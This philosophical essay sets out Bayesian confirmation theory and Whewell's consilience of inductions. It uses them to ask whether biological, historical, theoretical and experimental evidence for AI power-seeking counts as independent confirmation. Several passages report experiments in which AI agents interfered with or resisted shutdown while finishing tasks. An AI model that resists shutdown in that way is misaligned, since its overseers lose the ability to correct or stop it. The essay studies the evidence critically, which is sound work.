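# When Varied Evidence Counts as Independent Confirmation, and Whether the Evidence for Power-Seeking Does

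## The problem of counting evidence once or several times

Confirmation theory is the branch of the philosophy of science that studies how findings support hypotheses. One of its older problems is how much a second finding adds when it agrees with the first. The second usually adds some support, but how much depends on how the two findings came about, and sometimes it adds nothing. The problem matters in the debate over whether capable agents, including artificial ones, tend to seek power, meaning that they act to gain or keep resources, options or influence because these help with further goals. People who think they do cite biology, history, mathematical theorems and experiments on AI agents, but these may amount to fewer than four separate reasons.

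In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) introduce the general problem with an everyday example. Someone wants to know whether there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. Alex, a trustworthy friend but not a meteorologist, thinks there will be, and so does a second friend, Jessie. Jessie's opinion seems to make a storm even more likely. The two friends may have reached their conclusions separately, but if they both heard the same radio forecast, the person asking them risks counting that forecast twice.

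### Odds and likelihood ratios

Saying how much the second opinion is worth takes numbers. In the Bayesian approach, which Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls the predominant one in late twentieth-century philosophy of science, a probability between 0 and 1 measures how strongly a person expects a hypothesis to turn out true. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% makes odds of 3 to 1. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising such expectations, takes its simplest form in odds:

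O(H | E) = O(H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

H is the hypothesis, E is the finding, and the vertical bar means "given". The rule comes from dividing the ordinary form of the theorem for H by the same form for not-H, which cancels the overall probability of E. The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The finding supports the hypothesis if this ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves the odds unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1.

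The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) works through an example with American mortality figures. Of about 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000, some 2.4 million died that year, so a randomly chosen person had a probability of death of about 0.9%. People aged 75 or over made up 57% of those who died but only 5.6% of those who lived. Learning that the person was 75 or over therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10 and raises the probability of death to 8.2%. The likelihood ratio shows that this is strong evidence, but the person still very probably survived, because the final probability also depends on the starting odds.

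Now suppose that each friend, judging alone, is three times as likely to predict a storm when one is coming as when none is, and that the listener starts at even odds. Alex's prediction raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If Jessie judged separately, Jessie's prediction triples the odds again to 9 to 1, or 90%. Suppose instead that both friends faithfully repeat one radio forecast, which is also three times as likely to predict a storm when one is coming as when none is. Alex's report still triples the odds, but Jessie's multiplies them by 1 and leaves belief at 75%, because anyone who has heard Alex already knows what Jessie will say.

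One formula covers both cases:

O(H | E₁, E₂) = O(H) × P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not-H) × P(E₂ | H, E₁) / P(E₂ | not-H, E₁)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of the second finding for someone who already knows the first. It equals the second finding's own ratio when the two are conditionally independent. Two findings are independent given a hypothesis if, assuming the hypothesis is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Multiplying the findings' own ratios requires independence both given that H is true and given that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* extends the result to any number of findings and adds that the outcomes of distinct experiments will usually meet the condition. That seems fair for two well-run laboratory tests, but it needs an argument when one finding concerns a colony of bacteria and the other is a mathematical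 theorem.

### Two friends and one forecast

Friends don't always repeat forecasts accurately, and Pilditch and colleagues calculate a case that allows for this. In their example, forecasts are right 80% of the time, whether or not a storm is coming, and the listener initially thinks a storm is 50% likely. Alex's report raises that probability to 68%. Jessie's report then raises it to 82% if the two friends heard separate forecasts, or 76% if they heard the same one.

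These figures fit friends who correctly pass on what they heard four times in five. The gap arises because a second report adds less when both friends heard the same forecast. With separate forecasts, Jessie has a 68% chance of predicting a storm if one is coming and a 32% chance if none is, whatever Alex said. Her report therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1, like the first. With a shared forecast, Alex's report is also evidence of what Jessie heard. Once Alex has predicted a storm, Jessie's chance of predicting one is about 76% if a storm is coming and 50% if none is, so her report multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. It still helps by making it less likely that Alex misheard. However many friends relay the shared forecast, though, belief in a storm never passes 80%, the reliability of the forecast itself. Ten friends with ten separate forecasts would raise it above 99.9%.

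We can't distinguish the two situations from agreement alone. Even with separate forecasts, Alex's prediction raises the chance that Jessie will also predict a storm from 50% to about 56%, because both friends respond to the same weather. We should therefore expect good sources to agree. The problem is agreement beyond what the weather explains, and to detect it we need to know something about how the reports arose.

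A Bayesian network records such knowledge in a diagram, whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, and in a table of probabilities for each variable. In the textbook example that Pilditch and colleagues use, arrows run from "sprinkler" and from "rain" to "wet lawn", and the lawn's table needs an entry for each of the four combinations of sprinkler and rain. The sprinkler runs on a timer, so no arrow joins it to the rain, and nobody has to work out how often the two coincide. Leaving out arrows keeps large calculations manageable, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every yes-or-no variable.

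The storm example can be drawn in two ways. In the first drawing, arrows run from the storm to two forecasts, and from each forecast to one friend. Once we know whether a storm is coming, nothing connects Alex to Jessie. In the second, a single forecast sits between the storm and both friends, so they remain connected even when we know whether a storm is coming. The 82% and the 76% are calculated from these drawings and their tables, but the mathematics doesn't determine which drawing to use. As Pilditch and colleagues stress, such a calculation is only as good as the model of the situation behind it, and the same pattern of agreement can come from shared evidence, direct conferring or a shared background.

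Pilditch and colleagues add a complication about second-hand evidence. Suppose the listener never meets Alex or Jessie and hears only from Danny, who has talked to both. Danny predicts a storm 70% of the time when both friends do, 30% of the time when neither does, and half the time when they disagree. Danny's prediction then supports the storm equally well whether the friends heard one forecast or two. This happens because the table of probabilities places disagreement exactly halfway between the two kinds of agreement. Giving Danny the same table in both cases, which is the explanation Pilditch and colleagues offer, isn't enough to produce the tie. If Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, the prediction would multiply the odds by about 4.5 with separate forecasts and by 3.25 with a shared one. Pilditch and colleagues are still right that the table describes what Danny does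 with the friends' reports, and that a listener who wants to know what Danny ought to do with them must work out the dependence some other way. A reader who first sees the evidence for power-seeking already gathered into one essay is in roughly the same position as Danny's listener.

### Four bodies of evidence for one thesis

The hypothesis at issue comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which starts from the idea that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, from counting grains of sand to calculating the digits of pi. Some things would still help with many of these goals in many situations. An agent that cares only about the digits of pi can calculate more of them if it keeps running, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom therefore concludes that "these instrumental values are likely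 to be pursued by many intelligent agents", and calls this claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Later writers have applied it mainly to power.

Bostrom credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, which describe the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests a felt urge. Most people file tax returns whatever their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so.

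Arguments for the thesis draw on four bodies of evidence. The first concerns organisms such as bacteria and plants, which tend to spread until they have consumed the resources within reach, unless something such as a predator holds them back. The second concerns firms and states, and the standard historical example is kings and empires that gathered more than any one purpose seems to need. The third consists of theorems about idealised agents. The best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that in certain environments the best course of action for most possible goals is one that keeps options open. The fourth comes from experiments on AI agents. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) surveys earlier work in which some agents interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

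The counting problem already arises within these groups. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists four papers of power-seeking theorems published between 2016 and 2023. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the thesis, points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most such theorems build on one model that Turner and colleagues introduced. Likewise, the research group Palisade ran its shutdown experiments on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) cites that range to answer the objection that the behaviour is a quirk of one model or one company's training. The answer has some force, particularly since the models resisted shutdown at very different rates, but they all faced a test that one group designed.

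People do cite these bodies of evidence together. In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith released a draft of the report that became *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In the online discussion, a commenter remarked that a whole body of work shows that evolved systems are often power-seeking, and Carlsmith asked which work that was. The commenter mentioned Turner's theorems, as backing for a larger body of reasoning by analogy such as Omohundro's, then the literature on kings and empires, which was the main thing they had in mind, and then bacteria and plants. The reply covers most of the evidence available at the time, but it does not make clear whether the theorems are meant as further evidence for the claim or as an explanation of why the other evidence turns out as it does. In the same discussion, Turner suggested comparing the theorems with convergent evolution, in which separate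 lineages arrive at the same feature, and suspected that similar symmetry considerations lay behind both.

Experiments on language-model agents were added to the list later. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* describes such agents as the first widely accessible systems powerful enough for a detailed test of instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which measures how far they pursue instrumental behaviours, cites Tarsney's philosophical paper alongside the shutdown experiments. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats the theory and the experiments as two arguments and finds both insufficient, because the theoretical one needs substantial further assumptions and the empirical one needs substantially more evidence. It addresses a stronger claim than Bostrom's, about catastrophic difficulty in shutting AI systems down. But judging the arguments one at a time doesn't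 settle whether they would suffice together, which depends on whether they are independent.

Counting the same evidence several times can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives the thesis a probability of 10% before looking at any of the evidence, and that each of the four bodies of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the four are conditionally independent, they multiply the odds by 81, and the reader should end at 90%. If they all repeat the same information, they multiply the odds by only 3, and the reader should end at 25%.

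The ratios can be multiplied only if learning about any three of the bodies of evidence leaves the probability of the fourth unchanged, both assuming the thesis is true and assuming it is false. The assumption that it is false is harder to work with. Something else must then account for expanding bacteria, conquering kings and AI agents that resist shutdown, and one circumstance may account for several of them. Competition removes microbes, and perhaps kingdoms, that fail to grow. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of ambitious people. The more such shared circumstances explain the findings, the more each finding leads one to expect the others, and the closer the four come to counting as one. A theory of varied evidence has to settle how far this overlap goes and whether anything in the theorems or the experiments is free of it.

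## Whewell's consilience of inductions

William Whewell (1794–1866) argued that agreement between different kinds of fact is the best evidence a hypothesis can have. He was Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, and worked on minerals and tides as well as philosophy. According to Laura Snyder's *William Whewell* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he coined the English word "scientist" and insisted on finishing a long history of the sciences before writing about their method. His case for varied evidence rests largely on that history.

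### Inductions and their tests

Whewell thought the hardest part of induction was finding the idea that connects the particular cases. He thought the usual description of induction, as passing from particular cases to a general rule, left this step out. Tycho Brahe had recorded the positions of Mars, but nobody saw that they lay on an ellipse until Johannes Kepler tried that shape. Kepler then extended the rule from the recorded positions to the whole orbit, and from Mars to the other planets. In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences*, first published in 1840, Whewell called the connecting step the colligation, or binding together, of facts. His *Novum organon renovatum* (1858), a revision of part of that work, compares the facts to pearls that need a string.

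Whewell used the word "induction" both for this process and for the proposition it produces. In his phrase "consilience of inductions", the inductions are propositions. Scientists reach one proposition from one class of facts and another from a different class, and the two turn out to coincide. Whewell chose "consilience" because it means "jumping together".

A hypothesis has to fit the facts that prompted it. Whewell also wanted it to predict new cases of the same kind, explain facts of a different kind, and become simpler and more unified as it covered more facts.

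Whewell knew that false hypotheses can predict well. Greek astronomers correctly predicted eclipses with a theory that explained the motions of the planets by epicycles, small circles whose centres travel round larger ones. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly release, could often predict how chemicals would combine. Whewell took such successes to show that a hypothesis was valuable and largely true, but he thought consilience showed much more. In his view, a false hypothesis adjusted to fit one class of facts could not exactly fit a different class that nobody had in mind at the time, and he knew of no case in the history of science where this had happened.

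Whewell's example of a theory that did not grow simpler was the old view that light consists of particles. It explained reflection and refraction well enough. To explain the colours of thin plates, such as soap films, Newton gave the particles alternating "fits" in which a surface would transmit or reflect them easily. The theory needed complicated forces of attraction to explain the fringes at the edges of shadows. To explain polarisation, in which a ray behaves differently as one turns a suitable crystal around it, the particles had to have sides. Crystals that split a ray in two required yet another force. Whewell compared the result to a machine whose parts "hold together only while" the philosopher who built it "presses them." He considered growing simplicity hardly different from consilience, since a hypothesis that already explains a new class of facts needs no new part to explain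 them.

### Gravitation

Newton hypothesised that the sun attracts each planet with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance. According to Whewell, this hypothesis came from Kepler's third law, that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. If we treat the orbits as circles, a planet with orbital radius r and period T accelerates towards the sun at 4π²r/T². Since T² is proportional to r³, this acceleration is proportional to r/r³, which is 1/r².

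The same force explained Kepler's first law, that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The third law compares different planets, whereas the first describes a single planet as its distance from the sun changes. Newton proved that if the force on a planet in such an ellipse always points to the sun, it must vary as the inverse square of the distance. Two regularities that nobody had connected therefore led to the same law. Whewell also counted Kepler's second law, that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The second law adds less than he suggests, because it would hold for any force directed at the sun, however the force varied with distance.

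Whewell was more impressed by the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the Earth's axis that takes about 26,000 years. Astronomers had inferred universal gravitation from perturbations, the small departures of the moon and planets from regular orbits that arise because these bodies also attract one another. They had known of precession since antiquity but had no reason to connect it with the moon's irregular path, because precession changes the direction the Earth's axis points, not the Earth's path through space. Yet if all matter attracts all other matter, the sun and moon must pull on the bulge around the Earth's equator, and this pull must slowly turn the axis.

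Falling bodies provided a further class of facts. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone at the surface, so the inverse-square law makes its acceleration 3,600 times smaller. Because the distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, the moon should fall away from a straight path in one minute as far as a stone falls in one second, or about 16 feet. (Whewell gives the moon's time as a second too, which must be a slip.) Newton's first calculation gave only 13 feet, and Whewell praises him for treating the difference as a disproof and laying the matter aside. Newton could not have altered the hypothesis to close the gap without spoiling its fit to the planets.

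### The wave theory of light

Whewell's other main example was the theory that light consists of waves. He traced it to the fringes of shadows, the bright and dark bands that appear where light passes the edge of an obstacle. The bands form because waves that arrive in step reinforce each other and waves that arrive out of step cancel. The colours of thin plates arise differently, when light reflects from two surfaces close together. Newton's hypothesis of "fits", which he invented to explain these colours, accounted for them but not for the fringes. The wave theory accounted for both, and Whewell thought it explained the colours better than Newton's hypothesis did.

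Thomas Young also calculated the wavelength of light from measurements of the fringes, and the result was very close to the one he had already calculated from thin plates. If light had no wavelength, the two results would not describe a common quantity, and we would have no reason to expect them to agree. Their agreement is much harder to explain away than the fact that waves can produce both fringes and colours.

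Another case involves calcite, a crystal that splits a ray of light in two. Christiaan Huygens explained the directions of the two rays by suggesting that some of the waves in the crystal spread out as spheroids. When Augustin Fresnel took up the idea, it turned out to explain how each ray was polarised as well. Whewell says that earlier mathematicians had found it hard even to represent this fact, let alone explain it.

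### The no-coincidence argument

"No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence", Whewell wrote of cases like these. His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The hypothesis accounts for two classes of facts that differ in kind.
2. One of these classes played no part in the formation of the hypothesis.
3. A false hypothesis formed from one class would be very unlikely to fit the other.
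4. So the hypothesis is true.

Forster (2004), in *CONSILIENCE*, a message to an online discussion list, asks what makes two facts different in kind but does not settle the question. It is difficult because a successful hypothesis changes how facts are classified. After Newton, planets and falling stones belong to the same kind because gravity moves both.

Whether a theory achieves consilience depends on how facts are sorted into classes, as one of Whewell's own examples shows. Natural philosophers once explained pumps, siphons and bellows by the principle that nature abhors a vacuum. Whewell thought the principle false as its supporters stated it, but useful because it brought together facts that belong to one class although they look different. They do belong to one class, since air pressure causes all of them. But Whewell has to apply the same standard to Newton's theory. If a common cause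 is enough to put facts in one class, then planets and stones are in one class too, and Newton's theory never achieved consilience. If looking different is enough to put facts in separate classes, then the horror of a vacuum achieved consilience despite being false.

The argument needs the two classes of facts to differ in a way that we can judge without first accepting the hypothesis. One way to judge this is to ask whether someone who knew the first class of facts but doubted the hypothesis would have had any reason to expect the second. Precession does well on this test, while Kepler's laws do less well because all three describe the same planets. The test connects variety of evidence to the elimination of rival hypotheses, an idea Whewell did not develop systematically.

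The premise about how the hypothesis was formed requires that nobody adjusted the hypothesis to fit the facts, because a hypothesis adjusted to a fact will fit it whether or not it is true. The facts can already be known. Newton, for example, knew about precession. Whewell thought predicting unknown facts was more impressive than explaining known ones, but his argument from consilience doesn't depend on that.

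It does not depend on the order of discovery either, and Whewell tells the story of polarisation in two orders. In one passage of the *Novum organon renovatum*, physicists develop the wave theory to explain double refraction, the splitting of rays in crystals, and find that it also explains polarisation. A few pages later, they start from polarisation, suppose that light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, and find that double refraction follows without any new assumption. Both versions serve Whewell's purpose because in each a single assumption covers both classes. The premise would be better if it required that fitting the hypothesis to one class leaves nothing to adjust for the other. The history of a discovery is useful evidence that the hypothesis meets this condition, but we could also check this by examining the hypothesis itself.

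Whewell's argument depends mainly on the claim that a false hypothesis would be unlikely to fit both classes of facts. Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, finds two explicit defences of this claim in Whewell. One appeals to the feeling of conviction that consilience produces, but that feeling is a poor guide to what is possible. The other appeals to the historical record, but no number of past successes could prove that a false theory will never achieve consilience.

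Coko suspects that Whewell's real reason was theological. Whewell believed that God had made the world according to certain ideas and had planted the beginnings of those ideas in human minds. This would limit the number of conceptions people could try and make it very unlikely that a wrong one could bind together two separate classes of facts. Without that assumption, we have to consider that other hypotheses, perhaps ones nobody has thought of, could fit the same facts equally well.

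The premises also do not establish the conclusion, because strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis improbable, as with the mortality figures. If a true hypothesis would certainly fit the second class of facts and a false one would have a 1 in 100 chance of fitting it, a successful fit raises the hypothesis's probability from 0.1% to only about 9%.

The number of hypotheses people have tried also matters. Whewell stressed that discoverers usually make many wrong guesses, which they and everyone else soon forget. If 100 false hypotheses each have an independent 1% chance of fitting the new class, the probability that at least one will fit is 63%. People who hear only about the one that fit will think they are seeing an extraordinary coincidence. Precise numerical agreement, such as Young's, makes this worry much less serious, because a false hypothesis is far less likely to match a precise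 number than a rough pattern.

### Mill's objection and the ether

John Stuart Mill attacked Whewell's account in his *System of Logic* (1843), and the two argued about it for years. Whewell had compared a scientist who predicts new facts to someone who copies an inscription and correctly guesses the last few letters, which are hidden. He thought this person must understand the inscription. Mill answered that a mistaken reading that fits all the visible letters might well fit the few hidden ones, for instance if the writer had deliberately given the text a double meaning. As Coko explains, Mill saw no difference here between prediction and consilience, because in both cases another hypothesis might account for the evidence just as well, whether or not anyone had expected the facts. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *inductive science* reports that Mill refused to accept theories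 such as the wave theory of light even as probable.

Whewell had a better comparison for consilience, in which two people decipher different inscriptions and arrive at the same alphabet. This answers part of Mill's objection. The hidden letters of one inscription are more evidence of the same kind, and a reading that fits the rest will probably fit them too, but a second inscription is a new opportunity to go wrong. A double meaning in one text would no longer be enough to mislead us, because both texts would have to suggest the same wrong alphabet.

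Whewell also challenged anyone with a fertile imagination to find another hypothesis that explained the moon's perturbations or the coloured fringes of shadows. Nobody did, but this is weaker support than he supposed because, as Mill pointed out, the true cause might be something we don't yet have the experience to imagine.

Whewell and Mill were closer on the coincidence itself than their language suggests. Mill agreed that the fit between light and the mathematics of waves could not be luck. He thought it showed that light obeys some of the same laws as waves, but not that anything was actually vibrating. He noted that gravity and the light from a lamp both weaken as the inverse square of the distance, yet nobody concludes that the same mechanism produces both.

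Later developments in physics support Mill on this point. The wave theory of Whewell's day included an ether, a medium thought to fill space and carry light as air carries sound. Physicists later abandoned the ether and replaced Newton's theory of gravitation with Einstein's. Coko observes that neither of Whewell's main examples is strictly true, so consilience can't be the guarantee of truth that Whewell took it to be.

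Whewell's own writings suggest a more modest position. He allowed that a good hypothesis may contain superfluous parts that scientists later remove, and he held that the laws of heat and attraction were certain "whatever image we may form to ourselves of their ultimate causes". We could say, then, that consilience supports only those parts of a theory that are needed to explain both classes of facts. Young's calculations required a wavelength and a rule for adding waves, both of which survive in modern optics, but no particular view of what the waves travelled through.

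Whewell was less cautious in his reply to Mill, where he said that the fringes of shadows make the ether's vibrations visible. We can easily pick out the parts of an old theory that its successes depended on when we already know which parts survived. With a current theory, we would have to check which assumptions each derivation uses.

### What the two inductions share

Later readers have disagreed about what consilience is. Larry Laudan's *William Whewell on the consilience of inductions* (1971) treats it as a matter of support. On this reading, a theory explains one law and then predicts another, which observation confirms, and Whewell wanted to know how much more we should believe the theory as a result. Laudan distinguished this from asking how far we should trust a further, untested prediction. His formulation is clear, but it doesn't specify what connects the two laws, and a theory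 could entail both laws just by joining two unrelated hypotheses with "and".

Menachem Fisch's *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (1985) explains consilience through changes in concepts. Sometimes a theory takes in an existing law by altering the law's concepts. In other cases, the theory's own concepts are "stretched" to cover a new class of facts. Fisch counts only stretching as genuine consilience and argues that it gives a theory extraordinarily high support.

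Newton's extension of attraction from the sun and its planets to all matter seems to be a case of this kind. Extending a hypothesis is a problem for an argument that requires that nobody has adjusted it. Newton, however, kept the same formula when he applied it more widely, and the formula determined what should happen in the new cases. If he had been able to extend it in several ways and choose the one that matched the facts, the match would have given the hypothesis very little support.

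Snyder writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the connection is a shared cause. Newton inferred from the motions of Jupiter's moons that an inverse-square force draws them towards Jupiter, and by a separate induction that a force of the same form draws the planets towards the sun. He then included falling bodies and concluded that all these events belong to one natural kind, whose members have the same cause. This explains why consilience seems to be more than a convenient way of summarising facts.

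The ether is a problem for this reading, because wave theorists attributed both fringes and film colours to waves in the ether, which does not exist. Someone who favours Snyder's view could reply that light waves do cause both, and that physicists of the time described those waves wrongly. That seems right to me, but then we can infer from consilience only that there is a common cause, and we remain unsure what it is like.

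Malcolm Forster's *Unification, Explanation, and the Composition of Causes in Newtonian Mechanics* (1988) focuses on how scientists measure the coefficients in scientific laws, such as the masses in the law of gravitation. Scientists measure these coefficients by fitting a law to data. On Forster's reading of Whewell, the coefficients represent the causes of the phenomena. The theory gains confirmation when the values measured in one phenomenon connect with those measured in another.

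In the 2004 message Forster uses the moon and an apple, each of which gives a measurement of the Earth's mass. With modern figures the check takes two lines. A body at distance d from the Earth's centre accelerates at a = GM/d², where M is the Earth's mass and G is a constant, so GM = a × d²:

- Apple: 9.81 m/s² × (6,371 km)² ≈ 3.98 × 10¹⁴ m³/s²
- Moon: 0.00272 m/s² × (384,400 km)² ≈ 4.02 × 10¹⁴ m³/s²

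The results differ by about 1%, mostly because the moon also pulls on the Earth. Strictly, each calculation gives the mass multiplied by the gravitational constant G, but G is the same in both, so their agreement is equally strong evidence.

Forster's reading has the advantage that the test can plainly fail, and we can apply it without first deciding what counts as a kind or a cause. It also avoids the problem of the ether, because Young's two wavelengths agree whatever carries the waves. And it excludes empty generalities such as Forster's example, the theory that everything is equal to everything else, which is highly unified but not consilient. The reading is harder to apply where there are no coefficients to measure. Forster asks whether consilience occurs outside physics, and suggests that Darwin at least connected phenomena that nobody had thought to connect.

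### Consilience and resemblance

On any of these readings, similarity between facts is not enough for a consilience. Gravity and lamplight both weaken as the inverse square of the distance, but we can't infer a lamp's brightness from its mass. Whewell agreed with Mill that such similarities give no ground for a common theory unless they amount to identities. The case of the moon and the apple differs from that of gravity and lamplight because the same quantity appears in both calculations, and its value in one determines what we should find in the other.

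The examples of power-seeking could share one explanation, or each could need its own. The phrase "seeking power" can describe bacteria, kings and AI agents alike. For a consilience, a single hypothesis, using "power" in the same sense throughout, would have to explain one of these classes and then lead us to expect something definite about another, such as which agents will seek power and which will not. If bacteria instead needed an explanation based on reproduction, kings one based on rivalry and AI agents one based on training, each fitted to its own case, the thesis would be in much the same position as the particle theory of light, which used "fits" to explain thin plates and "sides" to explain polarisation.

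## When the support from separate findings adds exactly

In a consilience, one hypothesis covers two classes of facts. How strongly the two classes together support it depends on whether they are independent, which can mean two things. Two findings are independent outright if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other when we assume nothing about the hypothesis. Conditional independence is a separate condition, and it is the one that lets us multiply likelihood ratios. Elliott Sober's *Independent Evidence About a Common Cause* (1989) distinguishes the two in discussing how to infer the state of a cause from its effects.

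Good evidence is rarely independent outright, as the example of the friends with separate forecasts showed. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) repeats an example from Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001). A newspaper and a radio station report the same baseball game. We would normally call them independent sources, but anyone who has heard one report will expect the other to agree.

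### Two findings with one cause

Suppose that a hypothesis H has a prior probability of 0.5, and that each of two findings has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. Suppose also that the findings are independent given H and independent given that H is false. Then:

- P(E₁) = P(E₂) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55
- P(E₁, E₂) = 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.425

If the findings were independent outright, the second figure would be 0.55², or 0.3025. They are strongly correlated, since learning the first raises the probability of the second from 55% to 77%. Yet their likelihood ratios multiply exactly. Each finding has a ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the pair has a ratio of 0.81/0.04 = 20.25, or 4.5². The first finding raises the probability of H to 0.818, and the two together raise it to 0.953.

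The correlation does no harm because H produces all of it. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics, made this pattern the basis of a general principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains, the principle holds that if two events are correlated, either one causes the other or an earlier event C causes both. In the last case the two events must be independent given C and independent given its absence, and C must make each of them more probable. From these conditions we can work out how large the correlation should be:

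P(A, B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not-C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not-C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not-C)]

With H as the cause, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1225, which is the difference between 0.425 and 0.3025. The more sharply each finding discriminates between H and its negation, the more strongly the two findings are correlated. Requiring findings to be independent even without conditioning on H would therefore exclude the best evidence.

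Unconditional independence isn't enough to justify multiplying likelihood ratios either. Wheeler and Scheines, in *Causation, Association and Confirmation*, describe a fan who missed a big game and wants to know whether the home team won. The home team's star player was healthy, and the visiting team's star was injured. These two facts are unrelated, but both affect the result. Suppose, for illustration, that each fact had a probability of 0.5, and that the home team had a 90% chance of winning with both advantages, 50% with one and 10% with neither. Either fact alone raises the probability of a win from 50% to 70%, a likelihood ratio of 2.33. Multiplying the two ratios gives 5.4, but the true ratio for the pair is 9. Multiplying fails because the facts are no longer independent once we assume a result. For example, if the home team lost although its star was healthy, the visitors' star was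 probably fit.

### Peirce's sum and Fitelson's test

In 1878 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out how strongly two independent arguments should together support a conclusion. He imagined two methods for answering yes-or-no questions, one right 81% of the time and the other 93%, each as likely to be right whether or not the other was. When they agree, the odds that their answer is correct are 81/19 × 93/7, or about 57 to 1. Peirce thought the strength of a belief should be the sum of the strengths that the separate arguments would produce. When odds multiply, their logarithms add, so he proposed measuring belief by the logarithm of the odds. In the example with H, each finding adds 0.65 to the base-10 logarithm of the odds, and the pair adds 1.31.

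Fitelson took Peirce's idea of arguments that neither weaken nor strengthen each other and turned it into a definition. Let c(H, E₁) be the support that E₁ gives H on some measure, and let c(H, E₁ | E₂) be the support it gives for someone who already knows E₂. The findings are confirmationally independent regarding H if

c(H, E₁ | E₂) = c(H, E₁) and c(H, E₂ | E₁) = c(H, E₂)

This definition depends on how we measure support, and philosophers have proposed several measures. The simplest subtracts the old probability of the hypothesis from the new one. Another divides the new probability by the old, and a third is the likelihood ratio. Applied to the example with H, they give different verdicts:

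| Measure of support | First finding | Second finding, once the first is known |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, P(H given E) − P(H) | 0.318 | 0.135 |
| Ratio, P(H given E) / P(H) | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Peirce's requirement that independent arguments should add does little to narrow the choice of measure. On the difference measure, for instance, the total change in probability is always the first change plus the second. If the second change is the same as it would have been without the first finding, the separate contributions add up to the total. Fitelson showed that a large class of measures meets Peirce's basic requirements in this way.

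He therefore added a further condition, that a measure of support should count two findings as confirmationally independent if the truth or falsity of H is all that connects them. The newspaper and radio reports should count as independent if the game is the only thing they share. The difference and ratio measures fail this test, as the table shows. Fitelson concluded that the only measures left are the likelihood ratio and those that rise and fall with it.

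Defenders of the other measures can correctly answer that belief changes less the second time, since a probability of 0.818 cannot rise by another 0.318. But the second finding is as good as the first, and the change is smaller only because less room is left below 1. A measure for counting bodies of evidence should not depend on the order in which somebody heard about them, so Fitelson's choice seems right to me. The choice doesn't affect what anyone should finally believe, because every measure describes the same move from 0.5 to 0.953. But multiplying the wrong quantities leads to errors, and someone who multiplied the starting probability of 0.5 by both ratios of 1.64 would get a probability of 134%.

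Peirce himself described a case in which adding gives the wrong answer. Someone takes a bean from a large bag and hides it, and we try to guess its colour by drawing other beans, putting each one back. If every black bean were a separate argument that the hidden bean is black, and every white bean a separate argument against, only the difference between the two counts would matter. Twenty black beans in a row would then support black only as strongly as 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones. Peirce used this absurd result against the view that probability is a degree of belief.

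A Bayesian can reply that the draws are not independent given the colour of the hidden bean, because they all depend on the mixture in the bag. Suppose we treat every mixture as equally likely at the start, an assumption that Peirce rejected. The first black bean then doubles the odds that the hidden bean is black, the second multiplies them by 3/2, and the twentieth by only 21/20. After twenty black beans, the odds are 21 to 1. If each bean had doubled them, they would be more than a million to 1. After 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones, the odds are almost even.

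### Correlation that the hypothesis creates

The shortfall on the ratio measure has an exact size. By Bayes's theorem, P(H | E)/P(H) equals P(E | H)/P(E), and the same holds when E is a pair of findings. We can compare the pair with the findings taken singly by writing

P(H | E₁, E₂) / P(H) = [P(H | E₁) / P(H)] × [P(H | E₂) / P(H)] × S

where

S = {P(E₁, E₂ | H) / [P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)]} ÷ {P(E₁, E₂) / [P(E₁) × P(E₂)]}

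Each expression in curly brackets measures correlation by dividing the probability of both findings by what it would be if they were independent. The first assumes that H is true, and the second does not. In the example, the findings are independent given H, so the first expression is 1. The second is 0.425/0.3025, or 1.405, so S is 1/1.405, or 0.712. The product 1.636 × 1.636 × 0.712 is 1.906, and multiplying the prior of 0.5 by this gives a posterior of 0.953.

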